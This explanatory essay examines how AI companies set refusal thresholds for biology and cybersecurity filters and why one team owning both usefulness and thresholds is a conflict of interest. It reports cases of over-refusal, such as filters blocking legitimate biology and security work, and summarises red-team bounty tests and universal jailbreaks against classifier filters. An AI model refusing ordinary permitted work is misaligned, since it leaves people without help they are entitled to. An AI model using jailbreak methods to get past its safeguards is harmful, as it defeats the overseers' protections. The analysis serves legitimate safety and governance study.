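# Conflicts of interest when one team owns an AI model's usefulness and its refusal thresholds

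## What a refusal threshold is and what joint ownership means

A refusal threshold is the level of estimated danger at which an AI model, or a filter around it, declines a request. Companies that sell access to large AI models choose that level for subjects such as biology and hacking, and they also need their models to be useful enough that people pay for them. Under joint ownership, one team or executive is accountable for the model's usefulness and also sets the refusal threshold or can change it.

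### A biology filter and a launch date

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company used this crude filter because tests showed that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, such a person's questions can look much like a biologist's, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

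Legitimate users ran into the filter at once. Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing genetic data, asked the new model to plan a rewrite of it in another programming language. The system flagged the request on safety grounds and offered him the older model instead, he writes in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026). In August Anthropic narrowed the filter and found that it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Professional research questions stayed blocked, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* confirms that the next version still blocked them.

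Anthropic does not say which team set the threshold or who could change it, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose a product team is responsible for customer satisfaction and can also edit the filter's rules. Paying biologists complain every day, and the next version launches in three weeks. This arrangement is worrying even if everyone on the team is honest. Each rule they loosen will raise the satisfaction score within days, but if one of those changes helps a poisoner, the team may not find out for years, and the score will never reflect it.

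### Thresholds for requests and thresholds for models

A commercial model's provider may use a filter to block a request before the model starts work. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because its developer trained it to. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. They gave 16 combinations of model and agent software 61 tasks based on published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the published-biology tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. In most combinations, the filter accounted for most refusals. This matters for ownership because a company can change a filter without retraining the model.

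Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Patro's rewrite looks like a clear example. Larger counts are harder to interpret. Refusals of the published-biology tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, but Wintermute and colleagues warn that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that even an ideal agent might refuse some. They also have a stake in the issue because they work at biology companies, and LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, on a "daily experience" of frustration with these models. The range does show that developers of competing products set very different refusal thresholds.

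One model can have two refusal thresholds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions a less restricted service and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

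When refusals fall, the filter may have got better at telling a medical student from a poisoner, or somebody may have decided to tolerate more danger. Better discrimination is possible. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that refusing more dangerous biology questions need not mean refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic describes its August change as finer sorting together with a smaller safety margin, meaning the very probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. It also checked that the new filter still generally fired on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But outsiders can't tell from an 85% drop alone which explanation is true, because that takes test results that the company holds.

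A capability threshold applies to the model as a whole and is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that studies such policies, collects the wording that companies use. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then add safeguards before release, but the threshold doesn't specify which questions those safeguards should stop.

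Capability thresholds mostly appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and set out how they will make decisions. METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework. Four more have joined them since, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two legal reasons that developers also have for publishing. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say.

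Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company applies its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should state in advance how much residual risk is acceptable, as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on doing so. They point out that without a stated limit, the choice of safeguards implicitly sets one. A filter's cut-off depends on how its owner weighs a missed threat against a wrongly blocked request. Even if nobody assigned it that responsibility, a product team that moves the cut-off is therefore also deciding how much risk the public bears.

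The word "uplift" can mean two different things in these discussions. A product manager who promises a "capability uplift" in the next version may mean a better product. In Microsoft's safety framework, as METR quotes it, "capability uplift" is what a model might give someone who is trying to build a weapon. "Usefulness" is a safer word for what a model does for legitimate users. "Misuse uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone attempting serious harm, compared with what that person could do without it. The comparison is essential because a model that recites a textbook adds little. The same skill can supply both usefulness and misuse uplift. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

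### When a trade-off becomes a conflict of interest

Under the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation puts them at risk of letting a secondary interest distort their judgement about a primary one. A primary interest is what the professional is there to protect, such as a patient's welfare. Secondary interests, such as money, promotion and favours to colleagues, are legitimate within limits. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so the invented product team has one from the day it receives both jobs, before it changes any rule.

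Joint ownership could be seen as an ordinary trade-off rather than a conflict of interest. Blocking biology questions also does harm, because it slows research that could lead to new medicines. The National Academies use the term "conflict of obligation" when two duties both have a fair claim to come first, and reassigning staff does not remove such a conflict. Wintermute and colleagues take a similar view of refusal, treating the acceptable level of dual-use risk as a sliding scale set by human values.

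The reply is right about the medicines but wrong about the satisfaction score. A patient's need for a new drug is a reason to loosen a filter. A manager's hope of hitting a launch date also creates pressure to loosen it, but doesn't justify doing so. Joint ownership makes the two hard to tell apart, because the team can defend any change that raises its score by citing the patients.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offer some rules of thumb for medical research that apply fairly well here. A conflict of interest must be removable in principle, and the bias it produces must run in a consistent direction. The product team's position meets both tests, because the company could give the filter to somebody else and the pressure is towards loosening it. A safety researcher's conviction that biology is the gravest danger in AI meets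 neither, in their view, because people cannot shed their training and beliefs, and such convictions bias different people in different directions. A safety team that answered for incidents but not for lost users would also have a conflict of interest, with the pressure towards refusing too much.

Bias skews the judgements themselves. A conflict of interest may or may not produce bias, and people with nothing at stake can be biased too. Misconduct is a wrongful act, such as hiding a failed test to save a launch date. A product team that sincerely concludes that questions about food toxins are safe to answer has a conflict of interest and perhaps a bias, but it has done nothing wrong. The National Academies argue that institutions should not wait for proof of anything worse than a conflict of interest, because outsiders can rarely establish motives and people competent to judge a decision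 may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The second reason is hard to dismiss when the damage might be an epidemic.

Under the National Academies' criteria, a conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is larger, the decision-maker has more discretion, or the possible harm is more widespread, and less severe when there is independent review. A team that owns both usefulness and refusal thresholds has wide discretion, because few companies have said what risk they accept.

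### Four degrees of joint ownership

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds a "structural conflict of interest" in the AI company as a whole. Developers compete on capability, speed and market position while judging when their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Reorganizing teams cannot remove this conflict, but it can change which level of management weighs competitiveness against safety, and how many people see the disagreement.

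| Degree | Who sets the refusal threshold | Who settles a dispute with the product side |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | The person accountable for usefulness | Nobody, since the dispute stays in one head |
| Same team | A colleague on the product team | The team's manager |
| Separate teams under one executive | A safety team | The executive in charge of both |
| Separate lines to the board | A safety lead outside the product line | The board of directors |

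Safety engineers already grade independence along these lines. In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, Sammarco and Fries (2003) distinguish an independent person from an independent department as assessors of mining equipment, and they tie the degree of independence to the level of safety the equipment must reach. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has similar levels. According to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated trade article and so a weak source, they rise from a different person, to a team with a different direct supervisor, to a department with its own management, resources and power over release.

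The mention of resources matters because a safety team can be separate on the organisation chart and still depend on the product executive for its budget and pay reviews. Access matters too. If company policy reserves the threshold for the safety team but product engineers can edit the filter's settings, the product team owns the threshold in practice. If the two teams report separately to the board, the company does not have joint ownership in the strict sense, though the directors also want the product to sell.

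### Why drugs, export licences, audits and computer security

AI companies have had only a few years to try out these arrangements, but some older fields have had decades. Four of those fields are similar enough to compare, because each has someone whose job is to refuse something that a colleague or paying client badly wants approved.

A drug maker wants to ship every batch and win approval for every product, while its own quality staff and a government regulator can each refuse. As with AI, the people at risk cannot judge the danger themselves. But a drug changes little after approval, whereas Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within two months of launch. Researchers can also count how many patients a drug hurts in a trial, but they cannot count attacks that have not happened. Stelling and colleagues point out more broadly that older high-risk industries learned safety from their accidents,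 which does not work if the first accident is irreversible.

Export licensing deals with dual-use goods, such as a machine tool that may serve a car factory or a missile programme, and governments want to allow the sale while keeping control. But a licensing officer considers a particular buyer and has time to make enquiries, while an AI filter judges a stranger's request in moments. The US government has also used export controls on AI models themselves. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, over a possible way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The broadcaster DW reported that the government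 lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

Auditing is the field to consult on conflicts of interest, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the same concern about AI. They said that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it, and that setting thresholds needs a process that people see as independent and open to challenge. However, auditors test a company's figures against settled standards, and none exist for refusals. Wintermute and colleagues say explicitly that their benchmark cannot prescribe one.

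The most direct remedy is separation of duties, a practice from computer security that divides a sensitive task so that no one person or team can complete it alone. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, and software can enforce the rule. The practice works best against fraud and accidental errors, which the second employee can catch by checking the payment against an invoice. A second reviewer of a refusal threshold has no comparable document to check it against, and the colleagues asking for the change may sincerely believe that it is safe.

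## How a misuse limit becomes a refused request

No company sets its refusal threshold in a single decision, which is partly why a second reviewer has nothing to check the threshold against. Staff imagine an attacker, test whether the model could help them, judge whether the help is serious enough to matter, and write rules about which requests to stop. They then train the model and its filter on those rules, choose the filter's cut-off, exempt some customers, and revise the result after launch. Companies differ in who approves each step, but somebody has discretion at every step, and choices that look minor can change how many people the system turns away.

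### From an imagined attacker to a crossed threshold

Companies begin with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the AI and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its overview of practice, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), that developers fit their safeguards to their threat models while "balancing risk reduction against preserving beneficial capabilities", so they consider usefulness from the start.

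A developer's choice of which attackers to guard against can put most of a subject off limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates people with a basic technical education, who might make a known chemical or biological weapon, from a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, who might develop a new one. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that by the time it released Fable 5, it was worried about well-funded attackers too, and models had become better at practical science. A well-funded team asks many of the same questions as a drug company, so the narrow filter would no longer have covered the attackers Anthropic was worried about. To cover them, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude filter that sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus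 4.8.

Staff also decide how bad an outcome must be before they plan for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applies to events at least as bad as COVID-19. A developer that plans only for pandemics can let its model answer some questions that a developer worried about a single mass poisoning would have its model refuse.

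The next step is to test the model. OpenAI describes its tests as proxies for real danger and decides in advance which scores would be worrying. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high one does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw the ability out. Testers choose the tasks, the tools and how hard to try. Anthropic, for example, asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. This suggested both a use in medicine and a route to dangerous viruses, neither of which a test of textbook knowledge would have revealed.

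Somebody must then judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI calls this "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, and no number defines "significantly". A company's default matters most when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. A company that waited for proof could release the same model without the stronger filter. In the affected subject, this judgement can determine whether the model refuses almost no requests or a great many.

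### Written rules define the mistakes

After a company decides to restrict a subject, its staff write down which uses to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block every prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. For Fable 5, it also aims to block "high-risk dual use" because it cannot yet tell who has permission. An example is penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. Anthropic intends to allow much "low-risk dual use", such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find, but the filter still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin. Debugging and other benign work should pass.

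These categories leave much to judgement. Under the July 2026 rules, searching for software flaws was high-risk if other widely available models could not find the same flaws. The boundary could therefore move whenever a competitor released a better model, even if Anthropic did not change the rules.

The rules reach the filter through its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics. One AI model then writes thousands of example requests and answers for each topic, and another is trained on them to score real conversations for danger. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a filter trained without examples of harmless chemistry will tend to block it. The constitution's scope also affects how much the filter refuses.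 When the constitution covered chemical weapons, the filter added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's chat service refused. When it also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods produced a wrong-refusal rate of about 1.74%.

The written rules also determine what counts as over-refusal. In September 2026, Anthropic began letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them. It reported that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Elsewhere in the announcement, it described this as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from the new permission, so Anthropic now counts as errors some blocks that its earlier rules required.

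### Training the model to give a safe answer

The same rules shape how the model responds. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that rewording a request could change the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when asked neutrally about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

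OpenAI took a different approach in GPT-5, judging the answer instead of the request. Under its revised policy, staff and graders consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work may now get a broad overview where the old policy called for a refusal. In training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that suggests something safer. It then practises, and a grading model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is the two scores multiplied together, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is.

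Small changes in grading can reverse the model's behaviour, so whoever writes the grading instructions sets part of the refusal threshold. For example, if a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and a general answer scores 0.5 and 1, multiplying the scores gives the detailed answer 0.6 and the general one 0.5, so training favours the detailed answer. If the grader lowers the detailed answer's safety score to 0.4, training favours the general answer.

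Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose a little on harmless and ambiguous requests. On malicious ones it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, because the model explained the risk or offered an alternative where the model trained with the older method just refused. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, safety stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

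GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the difference.

An AI grader produced the safety scores by applying OpenAI's own policy, so a looser policy would make some of the same answers count as "safe". OpenAI therefore also asked people who had not seen the policy to rate the answers. They rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for the older method, and found the new answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is decent evidence of a real improvement. But the new method also makes refusal counts harder to interpret, because a toxicologist who needs details and gets a general overview has received an answer but still can't do the work.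 *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later proposal, avoids this problem by leaving the refusal boundary unchanged and changing only what the model offers when it declines.

### When to refuse

A filter usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks a request. A simple calculation gives a neutral starting point. Suppose that answering a harmless request is worth b, answering a harmful one costs h, and refusing is worth nothing in either case. If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering it brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)b and an expected cost of ph. The company should refuse when the cost is larger than the benefit, which happens when

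p > b / (b + h)

With b = 1 and h = 999, the cut-off is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The company should then refuse a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 0.2% chance of harm is above the cut-off. This follows from the stakes, even though it sounds absurd to the person who is refused.

The value of h is hard to estimate because it is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that a harmful answer leads to one, and nobody can measure that chance well. The chance is small, since most people who get a harmful answer will never carry out an attack. If an attack would do as much harm as a billion ordinary answers do good, and one harmful answer in a million leads to an attack, h is 1,000. If the true figure is one in 100,000, h is 10,000 and the right cut-off is about ten times stricter. Even with perfect data, a team that feels one side's losses more keenly than the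 other's will misjudge b or h.

If a blocked request goes to a weaker model, the user still gets something, so the loss from a wrong block is only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If Opus 4.8 gives a student 80% of the value of Fable 5, that loss, b, falls from 1 to 0.2. The cut-off then falls from 0.001 to about 0.0002, provided that the weaker model gives an attacker little help. A fallback can therefore justify a stricter filter, though it helps less when a researcher has a task that only the stronger model can do.

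The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends Fable's launch filter in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He says users who object to getting the older model about 5% of the time should compare that with getting it 100% of the time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public without the filter. This is a good reason to launch with a crude filter, but it doesn't show that 5% remains right after launch. Mowshowitz himself wants the company to work towards 1% and then 0.1%.

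### A million requests

In this example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict cut-off catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. A loose cut-off on the same filter catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.05%. The last column shows a better filter that catches 95% and wrongly blocks 0.05%. The total cost uses b = 1 and h = 999.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Better filter |
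|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 | about 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Total cost of both errors | about 10,000 | about 20,500 | about 5,500 |

The loose cut-off refuses about 4,500 fewer harmless users than the strict one but lets through 15 more harmful requests. That is 300 users for each harmful request, so the strict cut-off is better whenever h is more than 300 times b. A manager who believes h is only 100 times b will sincerely prefer the loose cut-off, because its total harm would then be about 2,500b, compared with about 5,500b for the strict one.

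Choosing between the first two columns means accepting more of one error to get less of the other. Moving to the third column improves the trade-off, and everyone except the attacker gains. From outside, however, replacing the strict cut-off with the loose one looks almost the same as replacing it with the better filter. A chart of refusals would show a fall of nearly nine-tenths in both cases, from 5,095 blocks to 580 with the loose cut-off or 595 with the better filter. The difference appears only in the number of harmful requests missed, which is 20 with the loose cut-off and 5 with the better filter.

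The example oversimplifies by treating harmful requests as independent of one another. Someone making a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a filter that stops most of them may stop the project. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject, can evade the filter repeatedly. Developers therefore pay people to look for such methods, and a catch rate alone is weak evidence of security.

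### Better filters and chosen cut-offs

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict version of Anthropic's filter. They invited 405 people to attack it, offering rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold the protected model.

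The version with 0.38 points of extra refusals was much more practical, though running the model with it took 23.7% more computing. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of automatically generated attacks, while the model without a filter blocked 14%. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. This version was also tested only against automated attacks, while the long human test used the filter that refused 44%.

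To choose the practical filter's cut-offs, the team set limits on wrong refusals, such as an increase of no more than half a percentage point on one collection of chatbot conversations, and then looked for the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. This is a sensible engineering method, but it does not use h. If the next model is twice as dangerous, the b/(b + h) rule calls for a stricter cut-off, while a fixed allowance for wrong refusals leaves it unchanged. Ownership of the allowance matters because whoever sets it also decides how much security the company can have.

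*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which checks the user's request and the model's answer together instead of separately, as the older design did. This makes hidden meanings easier to spot. A first check, which takes very little compute, uses signals from inside the main model as it writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate filter. Because the first check only passes suspicious conversations on, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody.

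The team measured four designs. A "serious hole" here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious holes per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
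| Internal check, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design refused fewer people than the older one, cost far less to run, and had fewer holes that testers could find, so it improved the trade-off. The size of the security gain is uncertain because the last row is based on a single hole found in about 198,000 attempts, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours, although experts outside the reward programme had found some for the two-filter version.

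Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Most of that drop must come from something other than their new design, such as a different cut-off or different rules. In their table, a rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic when its cut-off was set to flag 0.1% of a standard set of conversations. That rebuilt system also had four universal jailbreaks.

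### Exemptions for trusted users

A request to break into a bank's network is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a firm that banks hire for that purpose. By checking who is asking, an AI company lowers the probability of harm (p) for some customers and can answer requests from them that it refuses from everyone else.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

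- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with government identification.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, with evidence such as a professional accreditation or a record of earlier tests.
- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 people.

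Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain off limits at every level. Anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's exemption, so applicants must also use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least weekly. OpenAI's similar programme for life scientists considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, then lets the model give more detail on dual-use topics while still blocking anything associated with weapons.

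Staff decide what evidence to accept and how quickly to review it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Applicants' requests are still refused while they wait. Independent researchers who test break-in methods can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their records. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

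Exemptions also affect the public threshold. Once most professional biologists have exempt access, the people whom the public filter blocks have less to lose on average, so a strict threshold is easier to defend. This argument holds only if the biologists actually receive that access. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, its life sciences programme had enrolled only its first participants.

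### Changes after launch

Anthropic adjusted Fable's filters at least three times between June and September 2026, and the first adjustment made them stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and their report prompted the June export controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

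But Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including competitors' products, could identify the same flaws. If so, an attacker gained almost nothing from using Fable, so h was close to zero for those requests and the neutral rule gave little reason to block them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The episode suggests that outside pressure can make a filter stricter than the risk justifies, just as commercial pressure can make it too loose.

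The August change to the biology filter was in the opposite direction. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter. Its announcement gives no figure for missed harmful requests, which is the number that differs between the last two columns of the million-request example.

Measured over-refusal rates also depend on whether they count sessions or requests. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05%, but they counted single requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A filter that blocks one request in a thousand at random will trigger in about 5% of 50-request sessions.

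Averages also hide which users are most affected by wrong refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's wrong refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate filter did. A novelist using Fable 5 might never have seen a refusal, but Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "reading a blog post", according to SC Media.

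Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. A wide margin should increase refusals, but interruptions fell 60% overall because the better filter and the new permission more than offset that increase. The filter still triggers more often than the one on Anthropic's less capable Opus 5.

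## Why joint ownership shifts the limit

A filter's cut-off depends on how much the company values answering a harmless request (b) and how much harm it expects from answering a harmful one (h). Under joint ownership, the person who chooses the cut-off may feel the loss of b much more than the harm h, or the reverse.

### An owner who feels part of the cost

The neutral rule refuses a request when its probability of being harmful is above b/(b + h), which is 0.001 when b = 1 and h = 999. Suppose the owner feels only a share u of the lost usefulness and a share m of the harm. The cut-off that looks right to this owner is

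ub / (ub + mh)

| Share of lost usefulness felt (u) | Share of harm felt (m) | Cut-off that looks right |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.001 |
| All | A tenth | about 0.01 |
| A tenth | All | about 0.0001 |
| A tenth | A tenth | 0.001 |

The owner in the second row will answer a request that has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, although the expected harm is about five times the expected benefit. The owner in the third row could be a safety team that is held responsible for every incident and never hears from the biologists it turns away. The bias can therefore lead to too many answers or too many refusals. The last row shows that an owner can care fairly little about both the harm from answering and the benefit lost by refusing, and still choose well, as long as it discounts both equally.

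A modest imbalance can change a decision. In the earlier example of a million requests, moving from the strict cut-off to the loose one is worthwhile only if h is below 300b. With h at 999, an owner who feels less than about 30% of the harm will make the move. If a third, even stricter setting would catch two more harmful requests but block another 5,000 harmless ones, a neutral owner would reject it, because 5,000 is more than 2 × 999. A safety team that feels a tenth of the lost usefulness would count those blocks as 500 and accept the setting.

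### Bonuses for the task that shows

A product team may feel the two harms unequally partly because of how companies reward work. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

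In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer sees a noisy measure of the results. Pay follows a straight-line formula:

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates, and β is a fixed salary. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, it can't pay a bonus for it, and the best bonus rate for the first task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

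B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort on one task makes that task, or the other one, more of a strain. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort that the worker withdraws from the second task for each extra unit put into the first. The rate's numerator is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work that it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ₁²), because a bonus then depends partly on luck.

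Suppose a company can measure usefulness perfectly, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. An extra hour on usefulness is worth 10, an extra hour on preventing misuse is worth 16, and each hour spent on usefulness takes half an hour from preventing misuse. The best bonus rate for usefulness is then 10 − (16 ÷ 2) = 2. A company that ignored misuse would set it at 10. If preventing misuse is worth 20 an hour, the best bonus rate is zero, even though usefulness is valuable and perfectly measured.

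Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer does best to pay a fixed wage when neglecting an unmeasured task would make the whole job worthless and every hour on one task comes out of the other. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they enjoy it. Their evidence is indirect. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. That fits the theory, since a company manager paid on commission might let the restaurant run down, but it could have other explanations.

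The model is about effort, and the problem is worse here because loosening a filter takes almost none. A team can raise its satisfaction score by spending months building a better filter or a minute changing the cut-off on the old one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. The best division gives each task to only one of them. One worker gets all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak bonuses, and the other gets all the easy-to-measure tasks, with strong bonuses. On this reasoning, a company could safely pay product staff for satisfaction scores if someone else, on something closer to a fixed salary, guarded against misuse. An employer can also forbid an activity that it can't price. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret rigid bureaucratic rules this way, and a rule that product engineers may not edit the filter would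 be an example.

They admit that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, because a factory worker on piece rates can often trade quality for speed. The same problem arises with refusal thresholds. A company can have one team improve the filter and another choose the cut-off. But it can't have separate teams set the number of wrong blocks and the number of missed threats, because a single cut-off determines both.

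### One investigator for two opposing causes

Even an owner with no preference between usefulness and safety may do the job badly. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, using a model that *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out and extends. In the model, a decision-maker can change a policy in either direction or leave it alone. For a filter, the choices would be to loosen it, tighten it or keep it as it is. Evidence may exist for either change, but somebody has to do the tedious work of looking for it. The decision-maker can see the evidence but can't write an enforceable contract about it, so pay for the search can depend only on the decision.

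Evidence for loosening a filter and evidence for tightening it cancel each other out. An investigator who finds a hundred wrongly blocked biologists has a case for loosening the filter. If the same investigator then finds an attack that the filter missed, that case fails and the filter stays as it was. An investigator whose bonus depends on changing the filter therefore has good reason to stop looking after finding the biologists.

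Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. Searching one side leads to a change, and so a bonus, with probability 0.4. Searching both sides leads to a change only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search adds 0.08 to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to cover that search's cost. With a bonus of 12.5, the company expects to pay 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for two searches that cost the investigator 2 in total.

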